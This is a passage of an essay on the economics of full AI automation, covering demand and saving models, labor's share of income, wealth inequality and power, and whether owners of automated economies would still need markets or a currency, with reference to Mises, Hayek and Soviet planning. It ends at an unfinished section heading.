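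The outcome is very different if the central bank does whatever keeps everyone employed. Firms expect to have customers, so they invest at once, and output gradually rises by the full 10 percent. Workers' consumption drops at first but ends up higher than before, because their smaller share of the larger output amounts to more. The same technology produces a slump or a boom depending on policy, which is a strong reason not to treat a collapse in demand as inevitable.

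Early on, automation reduces firms' need for workers, so keeping everyone employed requires lower real wages. Employers rarely cut pay in money terms, so prices have to rise instead, and the central bank must accept either more inflation or more unemployment. Later, when the investment boom is over, workers' weak spending lowers the interest rate needed for full employment. If that rate falls below zero, the central bank can't cut its own rate far enough to match, as in Imas's model. Fornaro and Wolf suggest that the government subsidize wages at capitalists' expense, which would lower firms' costs and give workers more to spend.

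The paper explicitly does not predict a slump, and its example involves a shift of only three percentage points in the capital share. Full automation would shift nearly all of the labor share, and a wage subsidy would do little with hardly any work left to subsidize.

### Jobs, wages and spending in 2026

The American economy in late 2026 shows some of the symptoms Fornaro and Wolf describe for the early stage. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Hourly wages rose 3 percent in a year while prices rose 3.7 percent, so an hour's work bought slightly less than before. Investment in AI was booming and helped manufacturers add 13,000 jobs.

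Other figures in the same report don't fit this account well. Unemployment fell to 4.0 percent because the number of people working or looking for work shrank by about 178,000 in the month. It had shrunk by a million over the year. Carl Weinberg, an economist Rainey quotes, called the report "awesomely strong" and argued that employers were running out of people to hire. If he is right, hiring is weak because workers are scarce, the opposite of what the models describe. Falling real wages are harder to reconcile with a shortage, but inflation has many possible causes besides automation.

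AI's role is clearer in layoffs. Employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November, up 71 percent from October, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*, a monthly count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. They blamed AI for 28 percent of the cuts. In Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), the firm's Andy Challenger says that consumer-goods makers and insurers, not just technology companies, were now giving AI as the reason. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030.

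The numbers look smaller over a longer period. Announced cuts from January to November were 41 percent lower than in the same months of 2025, and hiring plans were up 36 percent. The Chinese financial news site 中财网 reports in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) that employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts in those eleven months, 160 percent more than a year earlier. The United States has roughly 160 million payroll jobs, so even if every one of those cuts was permanent and really due to AI, they would amount to fewer than one job in a thousand. Some probably were not, since Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reported in October that labor data did not bear out employers' claims. Announced layoffs also exclude jobs that companies quietly leave unfilled, which may matter more for young people looking for a first job.

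Consumer spending was still growing in the third quarter of 2026, though perhaps more because of rising share prices than wages. Interest rates were also well above their lower limit. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) describes employers struggling with elevated rates, and Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026) reports that economists expected the next change to be an increase. A central bank would therefore have plenty of room to cut rates, at least at first, if AI caused a slump. The evidence from 2026 does not refute the models, because they assume a collapse in wages and nothing like that has happened.

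### When lower wages mean fewer machines

Lost wages could also slow the economy by reducing saving. *Robots Are Us*, a 2015 working paper by Seth Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff, Guillermo Lagarda and Jeffrey Sachs, describes an economy in which people work when young, save for old age, and spend all their savings before they die. Young people's savings are the only source of capital. Some of the young write code, which firms combine with capital to make goods. The others provide services that machines cannot, represented in the model by prayers.

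When code becomes more durable, demand for programmers rises at first because their work stays useful for longer. Wages rise, the young save more, and the economy booms. But old code accumulates, and new programmers must compete with code written by earlier generations. Kotlikoff's example is chess. Since a computer beat the world champion in 1997, hardly anyone has needed to hire a programmer to write software that can beat people. As programming jobs disappear, programmers move into services and push down wages there too. The young then save less, so the next generation has fewer machines to work with, which lowers wages again.

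Imas reports one simulation from the paper in which the young save little and the share of code that survives from one period to the next rises from zero to 70 percent. National income first rises by 7.8 percent, then falls to 4.2 percent below where it started. Capital falls by 65 percent and wages by 25 percent. The generation alive when the code improves gains, but people born later are worse off than if it had never improved. With a much higher saving rate, the same improvement makes people permanently better off.

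Kotlikoff, in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, describes this as demand limiting supply, which is easy to confuse with Ford's argument. Firms in the model have no trouble selling their goods, but capital runs short because young people cannot afford to buy enough of it from the old. The two arguments also need owners to behave in opposite ways. Imas's owners cause a slump by spending too little, while the owners in *Robots Are Us* shrink the economy by spending everything they have.

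Much therefore depends on whether owners leave their wealth to anyone. Kotlikoff contrasts his model with an influential one by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which households care about their descendants and pass on enough for them to share the gains. He thinks this assumption is too kind to older generations, who have left the young large public debts and environmental damage. His criticism may be fair for a typical retired couple living off their savings, but it is less convincing for the very rich, who own much of the capital and could not spend it all if they tried. Kotlikoff answers that they or their heirs would move it abroad and consume it over time, but he gives no evidence that they would consume it faster than it grew.

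Kotlikoff says journals repeatedly rejected *Robots Are Us* as too conjectural. Imas objects that each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, which would give governments and pension funds a long time to notice the shortage of capital and respond. He also points out that weak demand calls for giving money to people who will spend it, while a shortage of capital calls for giving it to people who will save. He proposes a public fund that pays everyone a dividend from shares they cannot sell, which would partly address both problems.

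### When machines pay for more machines

The shortage of capital would end if machines earned enough to pay for their own expansion. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, call this point automation breakaway. They divide income among workers, owners of physical capital and owners of artificial labour, their term for AI and robots that do work people would otherwise do. Breakaway occurs when

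saving from capital and artificial labour ≥ the cost of maintaining the machines and automating further

Suppose, with invented numbers, that output is 100, split equally between owners and workers, and continued automation costs 22 a year. Owners save 40 percent of their income, or 20, and workers save 10 percent, or 5, so automation can continue only with the help of workers' savings. If owners' income then rises to 60, they save 24 and can pay for everything themselves. Workers still earn 40, and people still do many of the tasks, so breakaway can come well before full automation. It can even come from automation that lowers output. If output fell to 98 but owners still received 60, they would still save 24.

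Breakaway can also be temporary. Edhan and Hellman assume that the remaining tasks get harder to automate, so automating another 1 percent of all tasks costs five times as much when 90 percent are automated as when half are. Unless automation slows, owners' savings have to grow fast enough to cover the rising cost. They also show that investors who expect wages to dwindle may start relying less on workers' savings early, while those savings are still useful.

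Wages might last longer than the number of automated tasks suggests, because most jobs combine several tasks. In the paper's simplest case, a job needs a person as long as any one of its core tasks does. If machines could do 90 percent of all tasks and every job had five core tasks drawn at random, 41 percent of jobs would still need a person. As machines took over the last tasks, total wages could fall toward zero while average pay in the few remaining jobs held steady or rose.

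Edhan and Hellman do not estimate how close any real economy is to breakaway. If workers save as little as other economists assume, breakaway may already have happened. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, workers save nothing, so owners pay for all investment from the beginning. *Robots Are Us* assumes instead that the young do all the saving, out of their wages. Real economies are somewhere in between, but the more concentrated the ownership of capital, the less automation depends on workers' savings.

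Even after breakaway, owners would still need customers. Edhan and Hellman assume that savings become investment, but Imas questions this, as do Fornaro and Wolf. Owners with 24 to invest might keep it in the bank because they doubted that anyone would buy what the new machines made. Until automation was complete, they would also need people for the tasks that machines could not do, and those people could ask for wages.

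## Does owning capital bring more power when machines do all the work?

As long as some tasks need people, owners have to pay them, and in the past wages have risen as machines multiplied. An extra hammer is worth little without someone to use it, so workers become more valuable as tools become plentiful. Full automation would end that pattern, and nearly all income could then go to owners. It is less clear whether their power would grow with their income. We assume for now that the law will go on protecting ownership as it does today, so that owners keep what their machines earn.

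### Why owners' share has not kept rising

How income divides depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, which measures how readily firms replace one with the other. If wages rise 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using about 20 percent more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. When the elasticity (σ) is constant, and neither technology nor the number of workers changes,

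capital's share ÷ labor's share = starting ratio × (multiple by which capital has grown)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Suppose capital starts with a third of income, so the ratio of capital income to labor income is 1 to 2, and the capital stock then grows a hundredfold. At an elasticity of 2, the exponent is one half, so the ratio rises tenfold to 5 to 1 and capital receives 83 percent of income. At an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio falls to 1 to 200 and capital receives about 0.5 percent. The table also shows the effect on output and wages, with output starting at 100.

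| Case | Output | Wages | Income from capital | Capital's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before capital grows | 100 | 67 | 33 | 33% |
| After, elasticity 0.5 | 149 | 148.5 | 0.7 | 0.5% |
| After, elasticity 1 | 464 | 309 | 155 | 33% |
| After, elasticity 2 | 1,600 | 267 | 1,333 | 83% |

Wages rise in every case, but whether labor's share of income rises or falls depends on the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, owners have a hundred times as much capital but earn far less from it than before, because there are too few workers to use it. Above 1, capital and labor are gross substitutes, so more capital does not raise labor's share, and owners as a group gain by accumulating more. The example leaves out inventions that let machines take over tasks they could not do before, which can lower wages directly.

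Most estimates for the past put the elasticity well below 1. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, which Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in December 2025, cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that found strong evidence that capital does not easily replace labor, at least in the United States. Trammell and Patel also point out that inventors mostly look for ways to save labor. In an economy with a hundred workers and a thousand robots that could each do a worker's job, making the robots 1 percent better would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1 percent better, so inventors would concentrate on the robots.

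### When fortunes would keep growing apart

Trammell and Patel responded to the French economist Thomas Piketty, whose *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) argued that wealth becomes ever more concentrated unless redistribution or shocks such as wars interrupt the process. The rich save more of their income than other people and earn higher returns on it. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, when accumulating capital lowered returns and raised wages, but will probably be right once robots can replace labor.

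Income inequality would depend first on who owned capital at the start. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and every kind of capital earned the same rate of return, incomes would become as unequal as wealth is now.

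Some kinds of capital would probably do better than others. Real estate, mostly people's own homes, makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans, and a cheap house is no use for making robots or chips. Shares in companies should do better, but the richest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of publicly traded stock, the next 9 percent own 39 percent, and the poorest half own 1 percent. Private companies, including many AI startups, now hold 19 percent of American corporate capital, up from 8 percent in 2000, and most small investors cannot buy into them.

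An unequal start would not by itself make inequality grow. If everyone paid the same tax rate, saved the same share of their income, earned the same return and suffered no sudden losses, all fortunes would grow at the same pace. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might then settle around 0.95. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Inequality keeps growing only if some people persistently save more or earn higher returns than others, and no tax, war or spendthrift heir undoes the difference. If two owners start equally rich and both earn 20 percent a year, but one reinvests all of it and the other only half, the first will be about six times as rich as the second after 20 years and 78 times as rich after 50. Today, if many people saved like the first owner, returns would fall and wages would rise, which would help everybody else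 catch up, but this would no longer happen under full automation.

Trammell and Patel add that, in the long run, nearly everything would go to owners who took about as much risk as maximizes long-term growth, because investors who took more would eventually go bust and those who took less would fall behind. New fortunes would also become rarer, since the profits of a company founded and run by AI would go to whoever owned the AI. Poor countries would lose their usual way of catching up, importing equipment that makes their cheap labor more productive.

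Whether the rich would keep earning higher returns is the least certain part of this. Trammell and Patel concede that AI might help small savers pool their money or judge what a private company is worth, but they expect this to narrow the gap in returns at most, not close it. Even if returns were equal, differences in saving would be enough to make wealth more unequal.

### Whether labor's share would fall to nothing

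In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, a reply to the essay, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI could push capital's share up a long way, but objects that this is different from a share of 100 percent. For the share to approach 100 percent while people's work still has some value, capital has to grow without limit, which requires each additional machine to earn enough to cover its yearly loss of value plus the return that savers want for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value a year and savers want 3 percent, a new machine has to earn 33 percent of its price every year, no matter how many machines already exist. If returns fell below that, perhaps because land ran short, owners would stop adding machines, and capital's share might settle at 70 or 80 percent.

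Much of that 30 percent is obsolescence. Albrecht argues that the rapid progress that would let AI replace labor also makes last year's AI worth less, so the two effects work against each other. This seems to be the weaker part of his reply. If next year's robot does the same work but costs 30 percent less, investors lose 30 percent of the value of this year's robot, but it can still do as much work as before, and the same savings buy 43 percent more robots. Shortages of land or energy would be a more serious obstacle, because better robots might not remove them. But even a share of 80 percent would be about twice what owners get today.

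Albrecht writes that labor would be worthless if machines could replace people at everything, but he largely sets aside this case, the closest to full automation. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works through it and finds a less drastic result for wages, though not for labor's share of income. In his model, computers with enough compute can do any kind of work, including physical work through robots, and compute grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, without which growth would stall (perhaps energy production), from supplementary work, which the economy could do without (perhaps crafts and hospitality). Machines end up doing all the bottleneck work, though people may work alongside them. Some supplementary work may stay entirely with people, but only because it pays less than the compute to replace them would cost.

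In the simplest version, where all work is bottleneck work, the economy ends up with the formula

output = A × (compute in machines + compute needed to replicate human work)

where A is the output from one unit of compute. Suppose it would take 100 units of compute to replicate everything that people do. When machines also have 100 units, workers earn half of all income. When machines have 9,900 units, workers earn 1 percent. Their wages have not fallen, but everything the economy has added has gone to the owners of compute.

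Restrepo also shows that if compute and labor are the only scarce inputs, total wages would be no lower than before AI could do everything. If they were lower, some workers could set up a zone without such AI and produce as much there as they used to. But the zone would also need land and energy, and would have to outbid data centers for them. Restrepo accepts this, and replies that the total of wages and income from land would still not fall. That would not protect a tenant who owns no land, and even if total wages rose, many people's wages could fall.

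Restrepo's figures suggest that labor's share could take a while to collapse. He puts the capacity of the world's computers at 10²¹ operations per second, and that of a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would therefore have at least 80,000 times the capacity of all the computers. If AI needed as much compute as a brain to do the same work, most income would still go to workers until there were vastly more chips. This is only a rough guide, because the estimate for computers dates from 2023 and AI might need much less compute than a brain. Restrepo also cites a possible long-run computing capacity of 10⁵⁴, which would make all human work negligible by comparison.

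His result is common. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* reports that labor's share of income falls toward zero in every standard model of automation and growth if automation goes far enough. Its reasoning is that if machines can do everything people can and greatly outnumber them, the machines' owners will collect more income in total than workers, just as non-Italians together earn more than Italians.

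Customers' preference for human workers is the main thing that could limit the owners' share of income. If customers spent more and more on human waiters and musicians as machine-made goods got cheaper, much of the owners' income would go back to workers as wages. Trammell and Patel's argument depends on machine-made alternatives being good enough to prevent this. Restrepo doubts that many people would insist on a human therapist if they could have a team of superhuman ones at any hour. He may well be right about therapy, but the argument is harder to make for live concerts, because the performer is part of what the audience pays for.

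### Buying results instead of hiring people

A larger share of income does not automatically bring more power. Rudolf Laine, who writes as L Rudolf L, argued that it would in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024). He uses "capital" for both productive assets and the money that can buy them, and he starts from how hard it is to buy talent today. Rich people hiring for a difficult project often cannot tell who is good at the work, and the few who are may not want the job. Samuel Langley had ample funding to build an airplane, but the Wright brothers, who ran a bicycle shop, beat him to it. Laine's modern example is Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, which started two years before SpaceX and fell far behind it. This example is weaker because SpaceX also had large investors and government contracts.

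AI that could replace labor would remove these obstacles. Once one AI system was an excellent researcher, anyone who could pay for the chips could run copies of it. The copies would be cheap, and they would not turn down dull work for something they cared about more. Laine adds that this holds only within the limits of their safety training. That exception is significant if the developer, rather than the buyer, sets those limits. Owners would also depend less on the consent of workers and soldiers.

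Laine concludes that money would buy results more reliably than ever. How much power this gives an owner depends on who they are competing with. If a small company and a large one can rent the same AI researcher, the large one can rent more copies. Ten times the money might buy almost ten times the research, with some lost to duplicated work, and a well-funded inventor like Samuel Langley would no longer lose to bicycle-shop owners like the Wright brothers. Two equally rich owners would still be evenly matched, so the new power would come at the expense of people who now make up for a lack of money with skill.

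Those people would also lose their ways to rise. An investment fund that now backs human founders could instead invest directly in hundreds of startups run by AI. Scientists would have to compete with machines that were better at science, and an original thinker might go unnoticed among the many ideas produced by AI. Laine thinks politics would change least, because voters probably want human politicians, and politicians make the rules about what machines may do. He doubts that governments would level wealth on purpose. He cites *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality, which found that all large reductions in inequality in the past came from total war, revolution, the collapse of states or pandemics.

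In a note he later added to the essay, Laine wrote that he worried less about inequality between people than about governments and companies having less reason to care about people in general once they no longer needed human work. Institutions could neglect a population without any inequality within it, for example if everyone were equally poor.

### Alexander's doubts

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World...* gives eight reasons to doubt Laine's conclusion. In some of them, he rejects the assumption that property rights will hold. For example, AI might kill everyone, or rule so benevolently that ownership no longer mattered. He is most convinced by the possibility that governments might keep control of AI and tax the rich heavily enough to level fortunes. Whether governments would do this depends on what leverage voters still had.

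His other reasons suggest that inequality would last but do little harm. There might be little to buy except prestige goods, such as old houses on Earth, or people might live in virtual worlds where anybody could feel like the richest person around. The galaxy has 400 billion stars and there are about 3,000 billionaires, so rich and poor could live on different planets and rarely meet. He also imagines billionaires ruling planets as immortal god-kings and competing for subjects by offering them good living conditions. But god-kings have great power over their subjects. Competition would restrain them only if they wanted subjects, and they would not need any if machines did the work.

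Another of his examples shows how people could become very rich without gaining on anyone richer. Suppose the economy grows so fast that investments return a thousandfold in a year, and everyone receives a basic income of $50,000. A person who invests half of it has $25 million a year later, while somebody who started with $1 billion has $1 trillion. The billionaire still has 40,000 times as much as the saver, because both earned the same return. Trammell and Patel expect the gap to widen, because they think the rich would save more and earn higher returns.

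Alexander returned to the subject in January 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He called a future in which a few oligarchs capture everything a "tiny shoreline" between annihilation and limitless plenty, and thought that most people would be fine even then. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10 percent of his wealth, so Alexander suggested that the worst case might be owning a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. The post is partly a joke, and in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415* he said he had wanted to inspire readers to think bigger than a job in business software. Its serious argument is that a small fraction of an enormous fortune could keep everybody comfortable. But that comfort is little evidence of power, because people who live on a gift have no say over whether it continues.

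### Whether richer people could still lose power

The hundredfold growth of capital at an elasticity of 2 shows how workers' consumption can rise while their power falls. Their income rises from 67 to 267, so they can buy four times as much of what the economy produces. But the supply of some things, such as a stretch of coast or a controlling stake in a particular company, does not grow with output. Workers as a group could have outbid owners for these by two to one before capital grew, but afterward owners could outbid workers by five to one.

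Workers would also lose the leverage they get from being able to strike. At an elasticity of 0.5, output would still fall to zero if everyone stopped working, however many machines there were. At an elasticity of 2, a general strike would cut output by 89 percent before capital grew a hundredfold, and by 31 percent afterward. In the simplest version of Restrepo's economy, the loss equals labor's share of income, so if that share were 1 percent, a strike by every worker in the world would cut output by 1 percent. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that "we would not be missed" if AI could do everything.

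A larger income gap does not have to mean a larger power gap. Owners who spend their extra income on houses live more comfortably without gaining power. But they could start buying influence at any time, while people with little income could not. How much influence they could buy would depend on what was for sale. Laws against bribery and limits on campaign spending exist partly to keep income gaps from becoming power gaps, and they would matter more as the income gap grew. The economist Paul Krugman expects existing inequality to make this separation harder to maintain. *AI in an Age of Oligarchy* (Krugman 2026) argues that AI will do more harm because it is arriving at a time of extreme economic and political inequality.

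The same issue arises in a dispute about the far future. In the epilogue to a scenario called *AI 2040*, some people buy other people's galaxies, which creates a permanent underclass that is rich by 2026 standards. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that the wealthy gain control only because people can trade their claims on space for assets on Earth, and that allowing such trades is a choice. Someone who traded a galaxy for a house by the sea might be happy with the deal for the rest of her life, but she would no longer have a say in what happened to the galaxy.

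## Would owners still need markets and a currency?

Elon Musk, who became the world's first trillionaire in June 2026, expects money to go out of use. At a conference in March 2026, he predicted that future AI would not use human currency and that only wattage and tonnage would matter to it (Wallstreetcn, *Elon Musk's latest interview*, 2026). In July, he told The Economist that money would not matter by 2036, because people want it only for goods and services, and robots would make more of both than anyone could consume (Lichtenberg, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*, 2026).

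Musk treats three claims as one: that goods will become free, that people will stop using money, and that physical units such as watts and tons will replace it. Any of them could be true without the others.

### Free goods and falling prices

Musk's case for free goods rests partly on deflation, a general fall in prices. Rogelberg (2026), in *Despite his new trillionaire status*, summarizes his reasoning: output will grow faster than the supply of money, so prices will fall until nobody needs a currency. Economists write the relation as

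amount of money × times each dollar changes hands per year = price level × output

If total spending stays at 1,000 while output rises from 100 to 1,000, the price level falls from 10 to 1. A dollar then buys ten times as much, which gives people more reason to hold dollars. But prices would not have to fall, because banks and central banks can create more money as output grows.

A good is free when there is enough for everyone who wants it at a price of zero and supplying it takes nothing away from other uses. Air usually qualifies, but electricity does not, even by Musk's account. In a World Economic Forum transcript from January 2026, he predicts that robots will satisfy every human want, but he also calls electrical power the limiting factor for AI and expects factories to make more chips than anyone can turn on. As long as power is short, electricity used for one owner's robots is unavailable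 for another's. Musk expects solar power in space to ease the shortage, but the owners' demand could grow along with the supply, because weapons and prestige projects can absorb almost any amount of output.

Food, clothes and other household goods could still become free, or too cheap to be worth charging for, but owners might not let the public have them. Lichtenberg reports that the investor Vinod Khosla would amend Musk's forecast that money won't matter by adding "only if the politics permits this great abundance."

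Even if households got everything for free, the owners who supplied them could still pay each other for inputs such as steel. Fortune (2025) quotes Musk calling money a "database for labor allocation", which nobody would need once machines met all human needs. Wages do help allocate labor, but prices also determine which factory gets copper and which data center gets electricity, and somebody would still have to make those decisions if there were no wages.

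Musk's own wealth is mostly company shares rather than money. Rogelberg reports that Musk told an interviewer his fortune was a percentage of some companies and was not sitting in a bank account. If the dollar disappeared, he would still have the shares, as long as other people continued to recognize them.

### Why several owners would trade

Suppose a unit of output needs one chip and one kilowatt of power. One owner has 100 kilowatts and 20 chips, and another has 20 kilowatts and 100 chips. Without trade, each can make only 20 units. If the first owner trades 40 kilowatts for 40 chips, each has 60 of both inputs and can make 60 units.

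They could also divide the gain unequally. If the first owner gave up 70 kilowatts for only 10 chips, it would make 30 units and the second would make 90. The first would still be better off than without a deal. The split depends on which input is scarcer and on which owner can more easily do without the deal, perhaps because it has another supplier or could soon build what it now has to buy.

Under full automation, an owner whose machines can build both power stations and chip plants might stop trading, but it could still gain from trade, even if it is better at making everything. Suppose the first owner's machines can add either 10 kilowatts of generating capacity or 10 chips in a month, and the second's can add either 6 kilowatts or 2 chips. To make one more chip, the first owner gives up one kilowatt and the second gives up three. If the first trades chips to the second for two kilowatts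 each, both gain. The English economist David Ricardo published this argument, now called comparative advantage, in 1817. It holds as long as the owners differ in how much of one good they give up to make another. Owners could copy each other's designs and software, so the lasting differences would probably come from sunlight, ore and land.

This assumes that both owners deliver what they promised and that neither finds it easier to take the chips by force. The owners do not yet need money, because two owners with two goods can barter.

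### What a common unit adds

Fifty goods form 50 × 49 ÷ 2 = 1,225 pairs, each with its own barter ratio. If everyone quotes prices in one of the goods, say chips, there are only 49 prices to track. This is the usual argument for a unit of account, but it is weaker for machines than for people because software could easily track a billion ratios.

The ratios would still have to be consistent with one another. If a chip trades for 2 kilowatts and a kilowatt trades for 3 kilograms of copper, a chip should trade for 6 kilograms of copper. If somebody sells chips for 5 kilograms of copper, a trader can buy one, swap it for 2 kilowatts, swap those for 6 kilograms of copper, and repeat until the gap closes. Once the ratios are consistent, anyone can express the value of every good in chips, copper, or an invented unit. Owners who trade a lot with one another would therefore get a unit of account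 with almost no extra effort, and they would probably use it.

Owners might more easily do without a medium of exchange. Suppose a power company wants chips, the chip maker wants copper, and the copper mine wants power. No two of them can complete a swap, a problem that money solves today. Software could instead arrange all three deliveries at once, or record the debts and cancel them against each other. If the power company owes the chip maker 50, the chip maker owes the mine 45, and the mine owes the power company 48, the debts total 143, but they can be settled if the power company pays the chip maker 2 and the mine pays the chip maker 3. Banks already settle much of what they owe each other this way.

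The chip maker still has to accept something for the last 5. If the same few owners deal with each other every month, it can carry the balance over to the next month. If there are thousands of owners, or they distrust each other, it will want an asset that strangers also accept, and whatever the owners choose would be money. So the need for a currency would depend heavily on how many owners were left.

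### One owner and no market

A single owner of all the mines, power stations and chip plants would have nobody to trade with. Economists have argued for a century about whether such an owner could run production sensibly, because socialists wanted the state to be that owner.

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state could not compare the costs of different ways of producing things. He accepted that money would survive among consumers. People would receive coupons for various goods and trade with each other, perhaps five cigarettes for a cigar, and something would come into use as a medium of exchange. But the state would never sell a mine or a turbine, so these would have no prices. Planners might know that they preferred 1,000 hectoliters of wine to 500 of oil, but they could not work out the cheapest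 way to get it. One of his examples is the choice between using a river to generate electricity and extending a coal mine. The two projects would use different amounts of steel, machinery and time, and without prices the planners would have no common unit for adding them up. A farmer can make such comparisons without prices because there are only a few steps between the work and the meal it produces.

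Mises expected money to vanish from production but survive among consumers. Musk's fully automated future might be almost the reverse, with consumers no longer using money but owners still needing it for production.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered Mises in the 1930s by arguing that planners could find prices by trial and error. A planning board would announce a price for every input and order managers to produce as cheaply as they could at those prices. It would then raise the price of anything in short supply and lower the price of anything in surplus.

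Planners can also calculate prices directly. Suppose the single owner has 120 units of power and 120 chips. A research run takes 1 unit of power and 2 chips, and the owner values it at 4. A robot takes 2 units of power and 1 chip, and the owner values it at 5. The best plan is 40 of each, which uses all the power and chips and is worth 360. One more unit of power would raise the total to 362, and one more chip would raise it to 361. So a unit of power is worth 2 to this owner and a chip is worth 1. An engineer with an idea for a project that needs 1 unit of power and 3 chips can then tell that it would use resources worth 5, without knowing anything else about the plan.

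Economists call these numbers shadow prices. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich worked out how to find them in 1939, after a plywood trust asked for help scheduling its machines. Nobody pays a shadow price, so the owner can use one without a currency.

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, agreed that a planner with complete information could work out how to allocate resources, though even a single mind in control of everything would have to assign them numerical values. But he objected that no planner ever has complete information. When tin becomes scarce, thousands of firms cut back because its price has gone up, and hardly any of them know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin. Much of what matters is local and short-lived, such as which ship is about to sail half empty. Statistics leave out such knowledge because they combine things that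 differ in place and quality.

Hayek also objected in 1940 that Lange's scheme gave managers no good reason to report their costs honestly, so the state would need many inspectors. Full automation might remove that problem, because machines aren't paid bonuses they could gain by misreporting costs, but only if the machines reliably did what the owner wanted.

### Commands inside firms and states

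Large companies already run much of their business without internal markets. The British economist Ronald Coase asked why in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937). A worker who moves from one department to another usually does so because a manager told him to, not because a price changed. Coase argued that markets are costly to use because people have to find out prices and negotiate contracts. A firm grows until organizing one more transaction by command would cost as much as making it on the market.

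AI could raise or lower that limit. It could make a huge company easier to manage, but it could also make small companies more practical by negotiating thousands of contracts in a second. Coase noticed that the telephone and the telegraph could also have either effect. His theory therefore gives no particular reason to expect full automation to end with a single owner, though owners might merge for other reasons, such as to gain strength.

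The existence of large firms doesn't refute Mises, because those firms can use outside prices. A car company can decide whether to make its own seats because it knows what other companies charge for them. Mises made the same point about state-owned enterprises in market economies, which could calculate because they could use the prices of the private firms around them. A single owner of everything would have no outside prices to use.

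The Soviet Union came closest to that position. Its planners set targets for important products in physical quantities, such as tons of steel, and a supply agency decided which factory received which materials. A factory with plenty of rubles could not buy steel without an allocation. Factories paid each other through book entries at the State Bank, while workers received wages and shopped in cash, and the authorities tried to keep the two kinds of ruble separate. If a factory ran out of money, the state usually covered its losses. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called this the soft budget constraint.

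So money gave people little power over Soviet production. A minister who could allocate steel had more of that power than anyone with a large savings account, and good apartments and country houses went mostly to people with the right position or connections. But the planners never got rid of prices. According to Yuri Maltsev, a former Soviet economist who wrote the foreword to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay, the government set 22 million of them. Markets also kept coming back unofficially, as factories employed fixers to barter for missing parts.

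Maltsev is hostile to the Soviet system, but hardly anyone disputes that it served consumers badly. He cites official figures showing that 234 of 277 basic consumer goods were missing from state distribution. The same system put the first satellite into orbit and kept up an arms race with a much richer rival. An owner who mainly wanted rockets and weapons might therefore tolerate much of the inefficiency that left Soviet shops so poorly stocked. The comparison is loose, because Soviet planners had to motivate millions of workers and had little computing power.

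### Whether AI planners would change the answer

In the 1960s, Lange wrote that he would now put the equations on a computer, which would solve them in less than a second. This was far too optimistic at the time. Maltsev recalls a joke by the Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko that even with computers, planners would need 30,000 years to finish a fully checked plan for the following year. If that had been a serious estimate, a computer 30,000 times as fast could have finished the plan in a year, and computers have improved by far more than that since the 1980s.

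Arithmetic no longer looks like the obstacle to planning an economy without markets. An economy with 10 million products has 100 trillion possible links between products, but if each product uses about 100 others directly, only a billion of those links matter. A modern AI chip can run through a billion numbers in a fraction of a second. A planner would have to repeat this many times and allow for dates and places, but the work would still be manageable.

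*Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, an older paper, assumes that the planners have effective property rights over all means of production and leaves aside how they choose their goals. Critics of socialism could object to both, since citizens disagree about goals. Neither would be a problem with a single private owner, because only one person's wishes would count. Machines could also report much of the local knowledge that Hayek thought would stay in people's heads. For example, a robot loading a ship could report at once that it is half-empty.

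The opposite view is that the economy would become harder to plan as planners improved. If every factory ran on AI, each would be inventing products and changing its methods by the hour, and a central planner would have to keep up with them all. Some information doesn't exist until somebody runs a test, such as whether a new alloy will crack after a year in orbit. Planning also takes compute that the owner could use for something else. Distance would make central planning harder still if owners expanded into space, as Musk hopes. A message takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so machines there would have to make many decisions locally.

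This second answer is a better argument for delegation than for markets or money. The owner could send the machines on Mars a list of shadow prices and let them make their own decisions, or give each factory a budget of credits to bid for energy. The credits would look like money, but the owner could cancel them at any time, and no factory could save enough to buy its independence. A single owner would probably need prices of some kind, but not a currency in which anyone else could hold wealth.

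### Taxes and the demand for a currency

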